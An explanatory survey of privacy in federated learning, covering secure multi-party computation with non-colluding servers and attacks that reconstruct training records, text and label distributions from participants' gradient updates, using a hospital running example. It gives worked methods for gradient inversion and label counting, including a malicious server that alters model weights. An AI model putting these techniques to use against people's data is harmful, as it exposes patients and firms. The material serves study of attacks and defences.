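In the standard version, the servers make the triples themselves. With the shares above, $ab = (6 + 7)(10 + 4)$. Server 1 can compute 6 × 10 and server 2 can compute 7 × 4, but 6 × 4 and 7 × 10 each need a number from both servers. For each of these products, one server encrypts its factor in a way that allows arithmetic on the hidden number, then sends it to the other. The other server multiplies it by its own factor, subtracts a random mask and returns the result for decryption. The decrypted result and the mask are the two servers' shares of the product. Oblivious transfer can do the same job. Neither method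 needs a supplier, but either one takes up most of the running time.

### Adding a third server

Three servers can multiply secrets without triples. In replicated sharing, a secret is the sum of three pieces, and each server holds two of them. For example, 7 = 1 + 2 + 4 and 5 = 3 + 10 + 3 (modulo 11). Multiplying the two sums gives nine products, and for each one some server holds both factors. The servers' subtotals are 8, 0 and 5, which add up to 2 as before. Any two servers together hold all three pieces, so the threshold is one.

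*High-throughput semi-honest secure three-party computation with an honest majority* describes a protocol in which each of three servers sends only one bit for every AND of two secret bits.

Comparisons are harder than multiplications when servers compute on hidden numbers. Neural networks repeatedly apply functions such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the servers must compare a hidden number with zero each time. Two-server systems typically use a garbled circuit for this comparison. Wagh and colleagues put the extra communication at a factor of 128 and use a third server to avoid it.

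Their method also works modulo 11, if 1 to 5 stand for positive numbers and 6 to 10 for negative ones, so that 7 means −4. Doubling a positive number gives an even result. Doubling a negative one wraps past 11 and gives an odd result, as when 7 becomes 14, which is 3. So the servers only need to know whether the doubled number is odd. The helper draws a random mask, say 9, and gives the two servers shares of the mask and of its last bit. The servers reveal the masked number to each other, 3 + 9 = 12, which is 1. They then get shares of the answer from the last bit of 1, the last bit of the mask and a hidden check of whether the sum wrapped. The real protocol does this with 64-bit numbers. Again, a helper that told either server the mask would give the secret away.

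### Which coalitions the designs withstand

Some designs spread trust across the participants instead of using extra servers. In *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), one company coordinates the training and divides the users into small committees. Each user splits their data into shares and sends them to the members of one committee, who compute shares of the gradient. The company learns only the total gradient over all committees. The attacker may control the company and a limited fraction of the users.

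Shamir sharing, the scheme the committees use, lets designers choose a threshold $t$ such that $t$ shares reveal nothing and $t + 1$ reveal the secret. Sun and colleagues pack $\ell$ values into one sharing to save work, but this typically requires a committee of more than $2(t + \ell - 1) + 1$ members. To withstand four curious members, a committee needs at least 10 members if it packs one value and 16 if it packs four.

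| Design | Curious coalition it withstands | Coalition that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers that make their own triples (Mohassel and Zhang) | One server and any number of data owners | Both servers |
| Two servers, triples from the data owners (Mohassel and Zhang) | One server, or any number of data owners | A server and the owners who supplied the triples |
| Two servers and a helper (Wagh and colleagues) | One server and any number of data owners | Any two servers |
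| Three servers with replicated shares | One server | Any two servers |
| One company and committees of users (Sun and colleagues) | The company and a limited fraction of users | More than the threshold in one committee |

Wagh and colleagues also show that a single malicious server learns nothing about the data if it does not see the output, but it can still spoil the result.

### What the assumption saves

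Kamara and colleagues explain the saving as follows. Suppose hospitals A and C want a server to help them with a joint computation, and C has a weak computer. If A may collude with the server, the two are in effect a single party. A protocol that spares C most of the work is then a two-party protocol in which one side does far less work than the computation takes. At the time, the only known way to achieve this was fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data but is very slow.

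If A and the server do not collude, an efficient protocol is enough. A and C generate random bits together and keep them secret from the server. A uses the bits to scramble the circuit and its own input, and C uses them to scramble its input. The server evaluates the scrambled circuit and returns a result only the hospitals can decode. C's work depends only on the size of its input and output, however complicated the function is. But A knows the random bits, so if the server passed C's scrambled input to A, A could read it.

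Non-colluding servers save computation in machine learning by doing ordinary arithmetic on shares. According to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020), two servers can work on shares almost as efficiently as on the secret itself. In Mohassel and Zhang's system, once the triples exist, the servers train a linear regression using only integer multiplications and bit shifts. On 60,000 records with 784 features each, training took 1.4 seconds on a fast local network, and training a small neural network took 653 seconds. Including the time to make the triples, the neural network took 21,000 seconds, or nearly six hours.

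Wagh and colleagues used a third server to train the same network in about an hour. Their protocol was 79 times faster than the two-server version on a local network and 553 times faster over a long-distance connection. Some of this speedup comes from better engineering, but they also note that protocols which tolerate two colluding servers out of three need computationally heavy public-key tools such as oblivious transfer.

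*Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) compares protocols for combining updates from a fleet of vehicles. A protocol that withstands a malicious majority produced over 285 gigabytes of data before the main computation could begin, while one for honest-but-curious parties finished in under 30 seconds with almost no preparation. These two protocols differ both in whether parties may be malicious and in how many may collude. A third protocol, which withstands malicious parties only if most parties are honest, had moderate overhead, so much of the first protocol's overhead seems to come from allowing a majority to collude.

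Even when the servers are assumed not to collude, the overhead remains substantial. *VeilTune* (2026), a system for adapting language models on shares, keeps the large original model public so that each server can multiply its shares by the public weights on its own. With standard methods, matrix products made up only 9% of the communication in a training step, and non-linear functions accounted for nearly all the rest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that overhead has kept secure computation to a narrow set of uses. For NOMAI, Sun and colleagues report that training on small images of handwritten digits, with more than a million users, takes less than 350 milliseconds of computing per user for each iteration if the parties are honest but curious, and less than 700 milliseconds with protection against malicious parties.

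### Training without the assumption

The data owners could act as the servers and split every secret so that all of them must cooperate to read it. A coalition that leaves out an honest owner would then learn nothing, but the work grows with every owner who joins.

*Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this growth by never involving more than two parties at a time. Its example is a bank that wants to detect money laundering with data from several phone companies. The bank owns the model and works with one phone company in each training step. It can switch to another for the next step without extra overhead. All parties follow the protocol, but any of them may collude. If the bank colludes with one phone company, the only information the pair has from a second company is what the bank received from it directly.

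For a layer that multiplies by weights, the company encrypts its share of the layer's input. The bank multiplies the encrypted numbers by its weights, subtracts a random mask and sends the result back for the company to decrypt. Each side then has a share of the layer's output. Two servers use a similar method to make triples.

Pencil gives the bank the gradient for its weights in the clear at every step, whereas SecureML's servers see only shares of the gradient. Pencil's security proof allows this because the gradient is part of the bank's prescribed output. Phone companies that worry about what the bank could infer from the gradient can add random noise to it.

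Training this way is also slow. Liu and colleagues took 280 hours on a fast local network to train a small network on 50,000 colour photographs for ten passes. The two parties exchanged about 45 megabytes per photograph in each pass, or about 22 terabytes in total. Accuracy was 71.7%, against 72.3% for ordinary training. A similar run on handwritten digits took 7.8 hours. If the bank starts from a public image model and trains only a new top part, the faster version of the system can finish a run on the photographs in less than eight hours.

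This faster version cut the first two runs to 229 and 4.4 hours by doing the encrypted work in advance, but it weakens the guarantee. Each side mixes eight fixed masks in changing proportions instead of drawing a new random mask for every value. After more than eight uses, the other side can combine the messages so that the masks cancel, leaving an equation that links at least nine secret values. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the views are then no longer indistinguishable from simulated ones, but argue that this does no practical harm because solving the equation would mean searching about $2^{200}$ possibilities. Their argument assumes that the attacker knows none of the values, since an attacker who knew all but one could calculate the last.

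### Letting each client choose its servers

Most multi-server systems require all data owners to agree on the same servers and the same threshold. Scafuro and Verber (2025) object in *A New Paradigm for Server-Aided MPC* that a hospital may already have a contract with a different cloud company, and that a hospital with very sensitive data must either accept the others' threshold or stay out. If too many servers are corrupt, all the data owners lose their privacy at once.

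In this design, client $i$ picks its own $m_i$ servers and its own threshold $\tau_i$, from 1 to $m_i - 1$. It sends shares only to those servers, and its input stays private as long as at most $\tau_i$ of them are corrupt, whatever the other clients choose.

In one example, Alice uses AWS and Azure with a threshold of 1, Bob uses Google, IBM and Red Hat with a threshold of 2, and Charlie uses Google, Azure and Oracle with a threshold of 1. If every company except AWS is corrupt, only Alice keeps her privacy. The drawback of a threshold that is high relative to the number of servers is that a client needs a larger share of its servers to rebuild its data. Alice needs both of hers, whereas a client with five servers and a threshold of 2 needs only three.

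Alice's protection does not cover what the output reveals. If the three are adding their numbers, the corrupt companies can subtract Bob's and Charlie's from the total to get Alice's, as two of the hospitals could earlier. Corrupt servers can also replace Bob's input with one of their own, which makes the result wrong for everybody.

Alice must be safe even if all the servers but one are malicious, so the servers have to run a protocol that is secure in that case. Inside the secure computation, they also have to check signatures on the shares, rebuild the inputs and split the output into shares. Scafuro and Verber describe two ways to do this. In one, all the servers stay online and exchange a great deal of data. In the other, a single server computes on fully homomorphically encrypted data and proves that it did so correctly, while the rest only help to create the key and decrypt the result.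 The amount of data the clients send and receive doesn't depend on how complex the function is, but both versions demand a lot of work from the servers, and Scafuro and Verber leave finding a practical one to later research.

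## Reconstructing training records from one participant's updates

Plain federated learning uses none of the techniques from the last section. The server receives each hospital's update unaltered, and no simulation proof bounds what the server's operators can infer from it.

Published attacks vary in how much of a participant's training data they recover from its updates. Some recover a whole batch of training records exactly. Others, tested on up-to-date image models, produce only coloured noise even under conditions that favour the attacker. Most of the difference comes from the model's first layer, the kind of data, and how much training a participant does before sending its update.

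### Dividing one gradient by another

Suppose the hospitals' network begins with a fully connected layer, in which every neuron takes in every feature. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and adds a constant, the bias, which training adjusts together with the weights:

$$a = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$$

Raising $w_1$ a little raises $a$ by $x_1$ times as much, and raising $b$ raises $a$ by exactly as much. The loss depends on this neuron's weights and bias only through $a$, so

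$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}.$$

The neuron's row of the weight gradient is therefore its bias gradient times the input, so dividing the row by the bias gradient gives the input.

Suppose hospital C computes its gradient on one patient, whose age, blood pressure and laboratory value, measured from the average, are $x = (2, -1, 3)$. For one neuron that takes $x$ as input, C sends a bias gradient of 0.5 and a weight gradient of $0.5x = (1, -0.5, 1.5)$. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the patient's record. This works for any neuron that takes $x$ as input and has a nonzero bias gradient.

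With two patients in the batch, the server receives only the sum of their contributions. Let the second patient be $(4, 1, 1)$, and take three neurons:

| Neuron | Patient 1's part of the bias gradient | Patient 2's part | Weight gradient received | Bias gradient received | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (3, 0, 2) | 1 | (3, 0, 2) |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | (0, −0.75, 1.25) | 0.25 | (0, −3, 5) |
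| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | (1, −0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | (2, −1, 3) |

Neuron 1's ratio is halfway between the two patients' records and matches neither. Neuron 2's ratio is twice patient 1's record minus patient 2's. The patients' shares add up to one in both cases (½ + ½ and 2 − 1), and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that this holds for batches of any size. All the ratios must therefore lie on the flat surface that passes through the records, which for two patients is a straight line. The server can find this line but can't tell where on it the two records are.

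The surface narrows down the records more when they have more features. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but with a batch of 16 the surface leaves only 15 unknown numbers per photograph. With 50 patients and 30 features, the surface fills the whole space, so it rules out nothing. A logistic regression has a single neuron, so if hospital A computed one gradient on all its patients, the server would get one weighted mix of 6,000 records in each round.

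### Taking a batch apart

Patient 2 contributes nothing to neuron 3's gradient, which is common in networks that use ReLU because a neuron with a negative sum passes back no gradient. Neuron 3's ratio is therefore patient 1's exact record. The server can now calculate what patient 1 contributed to neuron 1 and subtract it, leaving a weight gradient of $(2, 0.5, 0.5)$ and a bias gradient of 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $(4, 1, 1)$, which is patient 2's record.

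Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, used this kind of subtraction in an attack, taking the idea from codes for recovering lost data. Their server must tell a real record, like neuron 3's ratio, from a mix, like neuron 1's, because subtracting a mix would spoil every later step. It runs each candidate through its own copy of the model with every possible label and calculates the bias gradient that the candidate would have caused. A real record gives an exact match with one label, which the server then knows is the record's label, while a mix gives no exact match with any label.

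A server that only observed a participant's updates recovered 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. It also recovered all 64 records in a batch of tabular data. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, the best earlier passive attack was limited to about 65 records for a network of the same width.

The cascade can begin only if some neurons each respond to just one record. If each neuron responded to each record with probability one half, the chance that a given neuron responded to exactly one of 100 records would be about $10^{-28}$. In practice, neurons respond very unevenly, and some respond only to atypical inputs. In the ImageNet tests, these inputs were unusually dark pictures. The attack recovered them early and recovered typical pictures late or never. If the same is true of patient records, the patients with the most unusual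 values are the most exposed.

The attack works only if the model starts with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU and the participant sends the gradient of a single step. Few image models start with such a layer, but small networks for tables of patient data commonly do. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the passive version on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and freshly drawn random weights, so their results describe the first round of training better than later rounds.

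### Searching for an image that fits

Most image models begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes in a small patch of the picture and many neurons share the same weights. Dividing gradients does not recover the picture from these layers, so an attacker has to search for it. Zhu and colleagues published the first such attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, in 2019.

1. The server makes up a random image and a random label.
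2. It runs them through its own copy of the model and computes the gradient they would have produced.
3. It measures how far this gradient is from the one the participant sent.
4. It changes the made-up image and label slightly to shrink the distance, and repeats this thousands of times.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write the general form of the search, known as gradient matching, as

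$$\min_{x,\,y}\; D\big(\nabla \ell(x,y),\, g\big) + \lambda\,\omega(x),$$

where $g$ is the gradient received, $D$ a distance and $\omega$ a penalty for images that look implausible. Zhu and colleagues used the ordinary straight-line distance and no penalty. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues replaced the distance with the cosine distance,

$$D = 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla \ell(x,y),\, g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla \ell(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert},$$

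which compares only the directions of the two gradients. By this measure $(1, -0.5, 1.5)$ and $(2, -1, 3)$ are at distance zero. Geiping and colleagues also added a penalty called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, because photographs are mostly smooth and noise is not. Later attacks usually work out the labels first, by methods that belong to the next section, and then search only for the image.

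Batch normalization, a step in many image networks that rescales activations using the mean and spread of the current batch, can also help an attacker. Participants may send running averages of these statistics along with their updates, and the attacker can penalise candidate images that don't match them. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, describes a more precise attack, in which the server recovers the batch's own statistics. With the usual settings, the new running average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's value. The server knows the old average because it sent it out, so it can solve for the batch's value. If the old mean was 2.0 and the new one is 2.3, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0.

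On a batch of 16 small photographs, using the exact statistics raised a standard similarity score from 0.030 to 0.054, where 1 means the images are identical. Both scores are very low, but some of the pictures were recognisable, which is why Valadi and colleagues also judged them by eye. The method requires a single local step and participants who send the statistics. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, point out that participants typically don't have to send them.

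Bouros and Liavas add their flat surfaces to the search as a further constraint. With batches of 64 small photographs and a three-layer fully connected network, this cut the perceptual distance between the recovered and original images from 0.482 to 0.206. With batches of 256, it made almost no difference (0.597 against 0.587).

An attacker who knows what kind of images to expect can improve its reconstructions. In *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), the server collects public images similar to the participants', computes updates from them and attacks those updates itself. It uses the resulting pairs of flawed reconstructions and original images, about 106,000 in one experiment, to train a denoising model that cleans up the results of real attacks. That experiment used the Cocktail Party attack, which separates the inputs mixed together in the gradients of a fully connected layer,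 much like separating the voices in a recording of several people talking at once.

For updates computed on 4 to 256 ImageNet pictures, the cleaned images were on average 27% closer to the originals on DreamSim, a measure designed to follow human judgement. The best reported improvement is 46%. Structural similarity hardly changed, and the uncleaned images scored better on an older perceptual measure, though Carletti and colleagues argue that this older measure is a poor guide to what a viewer would recognise. The test also made the attack easier, because the attacker's public images came from the same collection as the private ones.

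A learned prior also makes it harder to tell how much of a reconstruction comes from the participant's records. A denoiser trained on faces will produce a face, but some of its detail may come from the faces it was trained on. Guo and colleagues found that attacks that search the inputs of a pretrained image generator recover a picture's general content but not the original picture. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes such an attack on vision transformers, an image version of the networks behind language models, when participants train only small add-on matrices.

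A rough reconstruction is enough for some purposes. *DECIFR* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) considers firms that jointly train a model on microscope images of computer chips. The server has a library of standard circuit layouts, which manufacturers share under confidentiality agreements. It assumes that a layout is the label, reconstructs an image from a firm's update, and checks how well the image matches the layout. If they match well, the firm probably trained on that kind of circuit layer.

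In a test with two firms, each holding 50 images and taking about ten local steps per round, the method was right 94% of the time when a firm's images showed one type of layer and 78% of the time when they showed another. All the images were synthetic, and the server used the firms' true learning rate, though Lee and colleagues suggest it could find the rate by trial and error.

### Text

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention layer, which passes information between tokens, starts by multiplying the embeddings by a matrix of weights. This is another linear layer, so each column of its weight gradient is a mix of the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. As with the patients, the server can use these mixes to find a flat surface that contains all the embeddings. Any point on the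 patients' surface could be a patient, but tokens come from a fixed vocabulary that the server also has, so it can test them one by one to see whether their embeddings lie on the surface.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and "chest" is $(1, 0, 1)$, "pain" is $(0, 1, 1)$ and "fever" is $(1, 1, 0)$. The server receives a gradient with columns $(2, 1, 3)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$, which are weighted sums of the embeddings of the words in a participant's note. In both columns, the third number is the sum of the first two, so the same holds for any weighted sum of them. This is also true of "chest" and "pain" but not "fever", so the note mentioned chest pain.

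*DAGER* (Petrov et al., 2024) turns this into an attack. If the batch has $T$ tokens, the embeddings have $d$ dimensions and $T < d$, then under a mild condition the columns of the gradient span the same subspace as the embeddings. The attacker can then test a token by checking whether its embedding lies in that subspace, which is unlikely for a wrong token. Once $T$ reaches $d$, the subspace fills the whole space and every token passes the test.

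The server works out the order of the words from later layers. In models that write text from left to right, a token's representation depends only on that token and those before it, so the server can extend a sentence one token at a time. In models that read the whole text at once, it may have to try every arrangement. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of arrangements for two texts of 16 tokens at about $10^{35}$.

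DAGER's test is pass or fail, so it can reject the true tokens when slight errors in the gradient push them off the surface. TIGER instead minimises the distance from the surface. It starts from many random embeddings, moves each towards the surfaces it finds in the first 15 layers, and then replaces each with the nearest real token. Kalikman and colleagues tried both attacks on Gemma 3, a language model with four billion weights, using Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens. They also added random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the gradient. The scores measure the overlap between recovered and original tokens, and 100 is a perfect score.

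| Texts in the batch | Attack | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 93.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | TIGER | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 8 | DAGER | 85.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The model's accuracy after fine-tuning barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, so a participant could add enough noise to stop DAGER, notice no loss in quality and still reveal most of a single text. This noise alone did not provide differential privacy, which also requires limiting how much any one record can influence the update. Storing the gradients with 16 bits per number instead of 32 also stopped DAGER, reducing its score to zero, while TIGER's score fell from 99.1 to 94.5.

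On a model that reads the whole text at once, TIGER recovered many of the words but often in the wrong order. With batches of 16 texts, it scored 60.3 for words and 50.7 when order counted, compared with 23.3 and 17.4 for LAMP, an older search-based attack. Even the smallest amount of noise tested on this model lowered TIGER's word score to 22.3.

TIGER needs the gradient of a single step and the number and length of the texts, but no labels. Kalikman and colleagues used Wikipedia text both for the private passages and to choose the starting points of the search. The results hardly changed when they took the starting points from film reviews instead, so the attacker doesn't need text that closely resembles the private text.

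Many organisations fine-tune large language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains pairs of narrow matrices alongside it. The width of these matrices, called the rank, is typically between 1 and 64. Their gradients have only that many columns, and DAGER works only if the whole batch contains no more tokens than the rank. A single paragraph would usually contain more tokens than that.

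*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) overcomes the limit by using a malicious server. The server alters the weights of a pretrained model before sending it to the participants, so that each column of the gradient carries one particular token, and it spreads the tokens over several layers. At rank 4, the attack recovered 16-token texts perfectly or almost perfectly on three of four models, and with a batch of 64 texts it still recovered 42 to 52% of the tokens.

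The altered model is useless for its real purpose, but Sami and colleagues argue that phones often train overnight with nobody watching, and that the server needs only one round. Their results don't cover an honest-but-curious server. If the server follows the protocol, low-rank LoRA removes much of what DAGER uses, provided the hospitals can check which model they were given. A later section covers how the honest-but-curious assumption breaks down when the same server designs the model.

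### Modern image models at batch size one

When a search fails, it is hard to tell whether the gradient contains too little information about the image or the search itself went wrong. Valadi and colleagues built a probe to help distinguish these cases. It needs the true image, so it is a tool for defenders.

The probe moves in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image. At every fifth point, it checks whether any of ten random steps of the same length improves the match between the gradients more than the step towards the true image does. If random steps hardly ever do better, the gradient gives an attack starting from noise a direction to follow, but if they nearly always do, it gives none. The test takes about 4,000 passes through the model, while one attack takes about 10,000 passes that each need more computation.

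Valadi and colleagues first tested the attack on three object detectors, models that find and label things in a photograph. The setup favoured the attacker, with a batch of one image, a single local step and the correct labels. With normal training, the attack produced only noise or faint colour on all three, and a random step did better than the correct one at 97%, 88% and 91% of the points. The attack recovered a faint picture only from the smallest detector, YOLOv8-nano, and only when the participant trained it in the mode meant for making predictions.

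The likely reason is batch normalization. In training mode, the network rescales each image by that image's own statistics, so the gradient depends on the unknown image in a more complicated way. In prediction mode, the statistics are fixed.

They then attacked five image classifiers at the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, again one image at a time. The attack on Swin-T, a vision transformer, recovered a partly recognisable picture, but only noise when the batch grew to two. Reconstructions from its successor SwinV2-T and from ConvNeXt-T showed only traces of colour, and those from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 showed almost nothing. The two Swin models are similar in size, but the newer one normalises at a different point in each block. Two versions of ResNet18, an older network, differed in the same way, and the attack worked only on the one that normalises before each convolution.

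Normalization doesn't explain every failure. On small-image versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the attack failed even though the probe found a clear direction towards the true image. Valadi and colleagues then started the search from a noisy copy of the true image. The result was only about as good as the starting point, which suggests that many different images produce nearly the same gradient.

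They conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned models by gradient matching. This is good evidence for the models they tested, but it leaves a lot out:

- They tried one target image per setting, and they chose the ImageNet target because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, which may understate the risk for the other models.
- They excluded learned priors like GUIDE's. They note that GradViT, an attack that uses a pretrained network as a guide, reconstructed full-size images from a vision transformer.
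- They left out the Cocktail Party attack as one that needs a malicious server, although Carletti and colleagues and Bouros and Liavas both run it with a server that follows the protocol.
- They tested no text or tables.
- They warn that common models for medical images, which are small and work at low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

The failure of one method also doesn't show that the information is absent. Valadi and colleagues read their failures as a sign that the gradients don't contain enough information. That conclusion holds for gradient matching without outside help, but it would be risky to extend it to every use of the same gradient. Kalikman and colleagues mention an earlier method, APRIL, that recovers a transformer's input exactly when the batch contains one record, by solving equations instead of searching. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack is also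 passive and doesn't search.

### Which conditions decide the outcome

Du and colleagues and Guo and colleagues each reviewed the field, repeated many of the experiments, and concluded that passive attacks on images are much weaker in practice than the first demonstrations suggested. Du and colleagues rank assumptions about the attacker from level 0, where the attacker has the gradient, the model and the size of the data, to level 5, where a server tampers with the model. Levels 1 to 4 cover general knowledge about images, knowledge of the participants' data, details of their training settings, and normalization statistics. They regard everything from level 2 upwards as a strong assumption. An organiser can use this list to check a system, since participants control some of the items.

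The number of local training steps strongly affects how hard reconstruction is. If a hospital sends the gradient of one step, the server has exactly what the attacks need. If it takes many steps, the server sees only the weights before and after and has to estimate the path between them. Du and colleagues prove that reconstruction gets much harder as the number of steps grows. Attackers have partly adapted by fitting a stand-in model between the two sets of weights and using its gradient. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) instead combines gradients from several points along a curved path. This produced better reconstructions than the strongest earlier attack of this type on two datasets of small images, so taking several steps makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

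Larger batches and larger images also make the search harder. Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the product of batch size and pixel count. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 raises that part of the bound sevenfold. The proof assumes that the search has a single minimum, which is not true of real networks, so the bound explains a trend but guarantees nothing. The trend also applies only to searching, since the cascade succeeded on a batch of 128, a size at which most searches fail.

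Records are also harder to tell apart once a model is well trained, because different records then produce similar gradients. The same happens when many records in a batch have the same label. Du and colleagues found that attacks work only in the early stages of training. Hospitals could therefore lower the risk by starting from a model already trained on public data, although they would then have to trust whoever supplied it.

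Du and colleagues also report that simple changes to the update, such as rounding its numbers coarsely, defeat the attacks with little loss of accuracy. This is less reassuring for text, because the TIGER attack still worked when each number had half as many bits. Guo and colleagues advise participants to use more complicated architectures, larger batches and several local steps, and to inspect any model the server sends before training on it.

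### A Swedish hospital pilot

According to Valadi and colleagues, two healthcare providers in Sweden ran a project very close to the running example, using federated learning to improve models that predict which heart-failure patients will be readmitted. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed the pilot and reported in 2023 that, under the project's conditions, the weights of a provider's local model might contain sensitive information, which gradient inversion might expose. IMY acknowledged that such attacks are not easy, but thought they could still reveal private information from another participant. The providers did not extend the project, partly because of these concerns.

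Valadi and colleagues write that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable, and now tend to describe federated learning and similar techniques as ways to share data responsibly, as long as somebody assesses the specific risks. They cite a 2026 report by a government inquiry into privacy-enhancing technology in public administration, so the change may be more in Swedish policy generally than in IMY's own position. Several of the team work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, and they regard the end of the pilot as a loss to healthcare.

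Their experiments don't show that IMY was wrong, because the pilot used tables of patient data and they tested images, as they say. For tables, the more relevant evidence is the division at the start of this section and the cascade that builds on it. If the providers had used a small network with a fully connected first layer and sent the gradient of one step on 64 patients in the first round, they would have come close to the conditions under which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch. That attack would not have applied if the providers had sent only the weights after several hundred local steps.

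## Inferring labels and data distributions, and what participants learn about each other

Labels are much easier than images to recover from an update, and the overall mix of labels can itself be valuable. Dai, Zhou and Fu (2024), in *Decaf*, give the examples of a shop's range of goods and the fraction of cancer patients in a dataset. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, imagine a healthcare institution that works out how common a disease is elsewhere, stockpiles the medicine and manipulates the price.

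### Counting labels from the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, which is a weighted sum plus a bias, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. For a batch of $n$ records, of which $n_c$ have label $c$, the gradient for the bias of class $c$ is then

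$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_c} = \bar p_c - \frac{n_c}{n},$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ over the batch. The server receives the left-hand side, so if it knows $\bar p_c$ it can solve for $n_c$.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to sort scans into ten diagnoses and computes a gradient on 20 scans. The model is untrained and gives every diagnosis a probability of 0.1. If the bias gradient for pneumonia is −0.25, the share of pneumonia scans is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, or seven scans. A gradient of 0 would mean two pneumonia scans, and a gradient of 0.1 would mean none.

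A yes-or-no model works the same way, except that it has a single bias. If hospital A computes its first gradient on all 6,000 patients while the model still predicts 0.5 for everyone, the server can infer from a bias gradient of 0.38 that 12% of them came back as emergencies. A large batch makes individual records harder to reconstruct, but it doesn't hide this percentage.

Leaving out the bias does little to hide the labels. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) points out that the gradient of the last layer's weights also reveals them, because each record's contribution to the row for class $c$ is its probability-minus-label difference times its activations. *GDBR* (2024) attacks participants who encrypt part of their gradient. It reconstructs the gradient at the output from the part they still share, then counts the labels with the formula above.

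### When the server has to guess the predictions

The formula requires the model's average prediction on records the server has never seen. For an untrained model, assuming uniform predictions is close enough. Suppose the trained model gives 0.91 to the right diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the others. The same seven pneumonia scans now produce a gradient of only −0.025. A server that still assumed uniform predictions would estimate 2.5 pneumonia scans. If it instead tested the model on public scans and found that the right diagnosis received an average of 0.95, it would estimate 11.

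Taking several local steps causes a different error. As a hospital trains on its own scans, the model predicts that hospital's common diagnoses more often, so later gradients shrink. Say the average prediction for pneumonia is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 over four steps, with seven pneumonia scans in every batch of 20. The gradients are −0.25, −0.20, −0.15 and −0.10, which average −0.175. The server sees only the total, so if it used the starting prediction throughout, it would estimate 5.5 pneumonia scans per batch instead of seven.

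In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, Chen and Vikalo (2024) correct for both errors. Their server uses a small set of public records to measure how much probability the model gives to each wrong class, and finds the label counts that best explain the update. When participants train for several epochs, the server guesses the counts, simulates how the predictions would have changed during training, and compares the result with the model it received. It then adjusts the guess and repeats.

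On untrained models with one local epoch, the method recovered at least 99% of the labels in every setting tested. With ten epochs, it still recovered at least 90% of labels and identified at least 84% of classes correctly. The method's accuracy fell to about 80% once the model was 80% accurate. Five public records per class worked almost as well as a hundred.

The server needs to know the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs, which an organiser normally sets. Chen and Vikalo also derived corrections for momentum and several FedAvg variants, so switching to one of these does not by itself protect the labels.

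In Dai and colleagues' method, the server trains the current model on a few public examples of one class at a time, sometimes only two, and records how the last layer changes. It then looks for the mixture of these changes that best matches the participant's update. When participants had some records of every class, the estimated share of each class was off by less than five percentage points. The method also identified all the classes that a participant lacked.

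Absent classes are easier to detect because only a record of class $c$ can make that class's bias gradient negative. A negative entry therefore proves that the class is present. But a class can be present without a negative entry, as Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) found in *Federated Art Chase* when they attacked a sketch classifier that was already 97.5% accurate.

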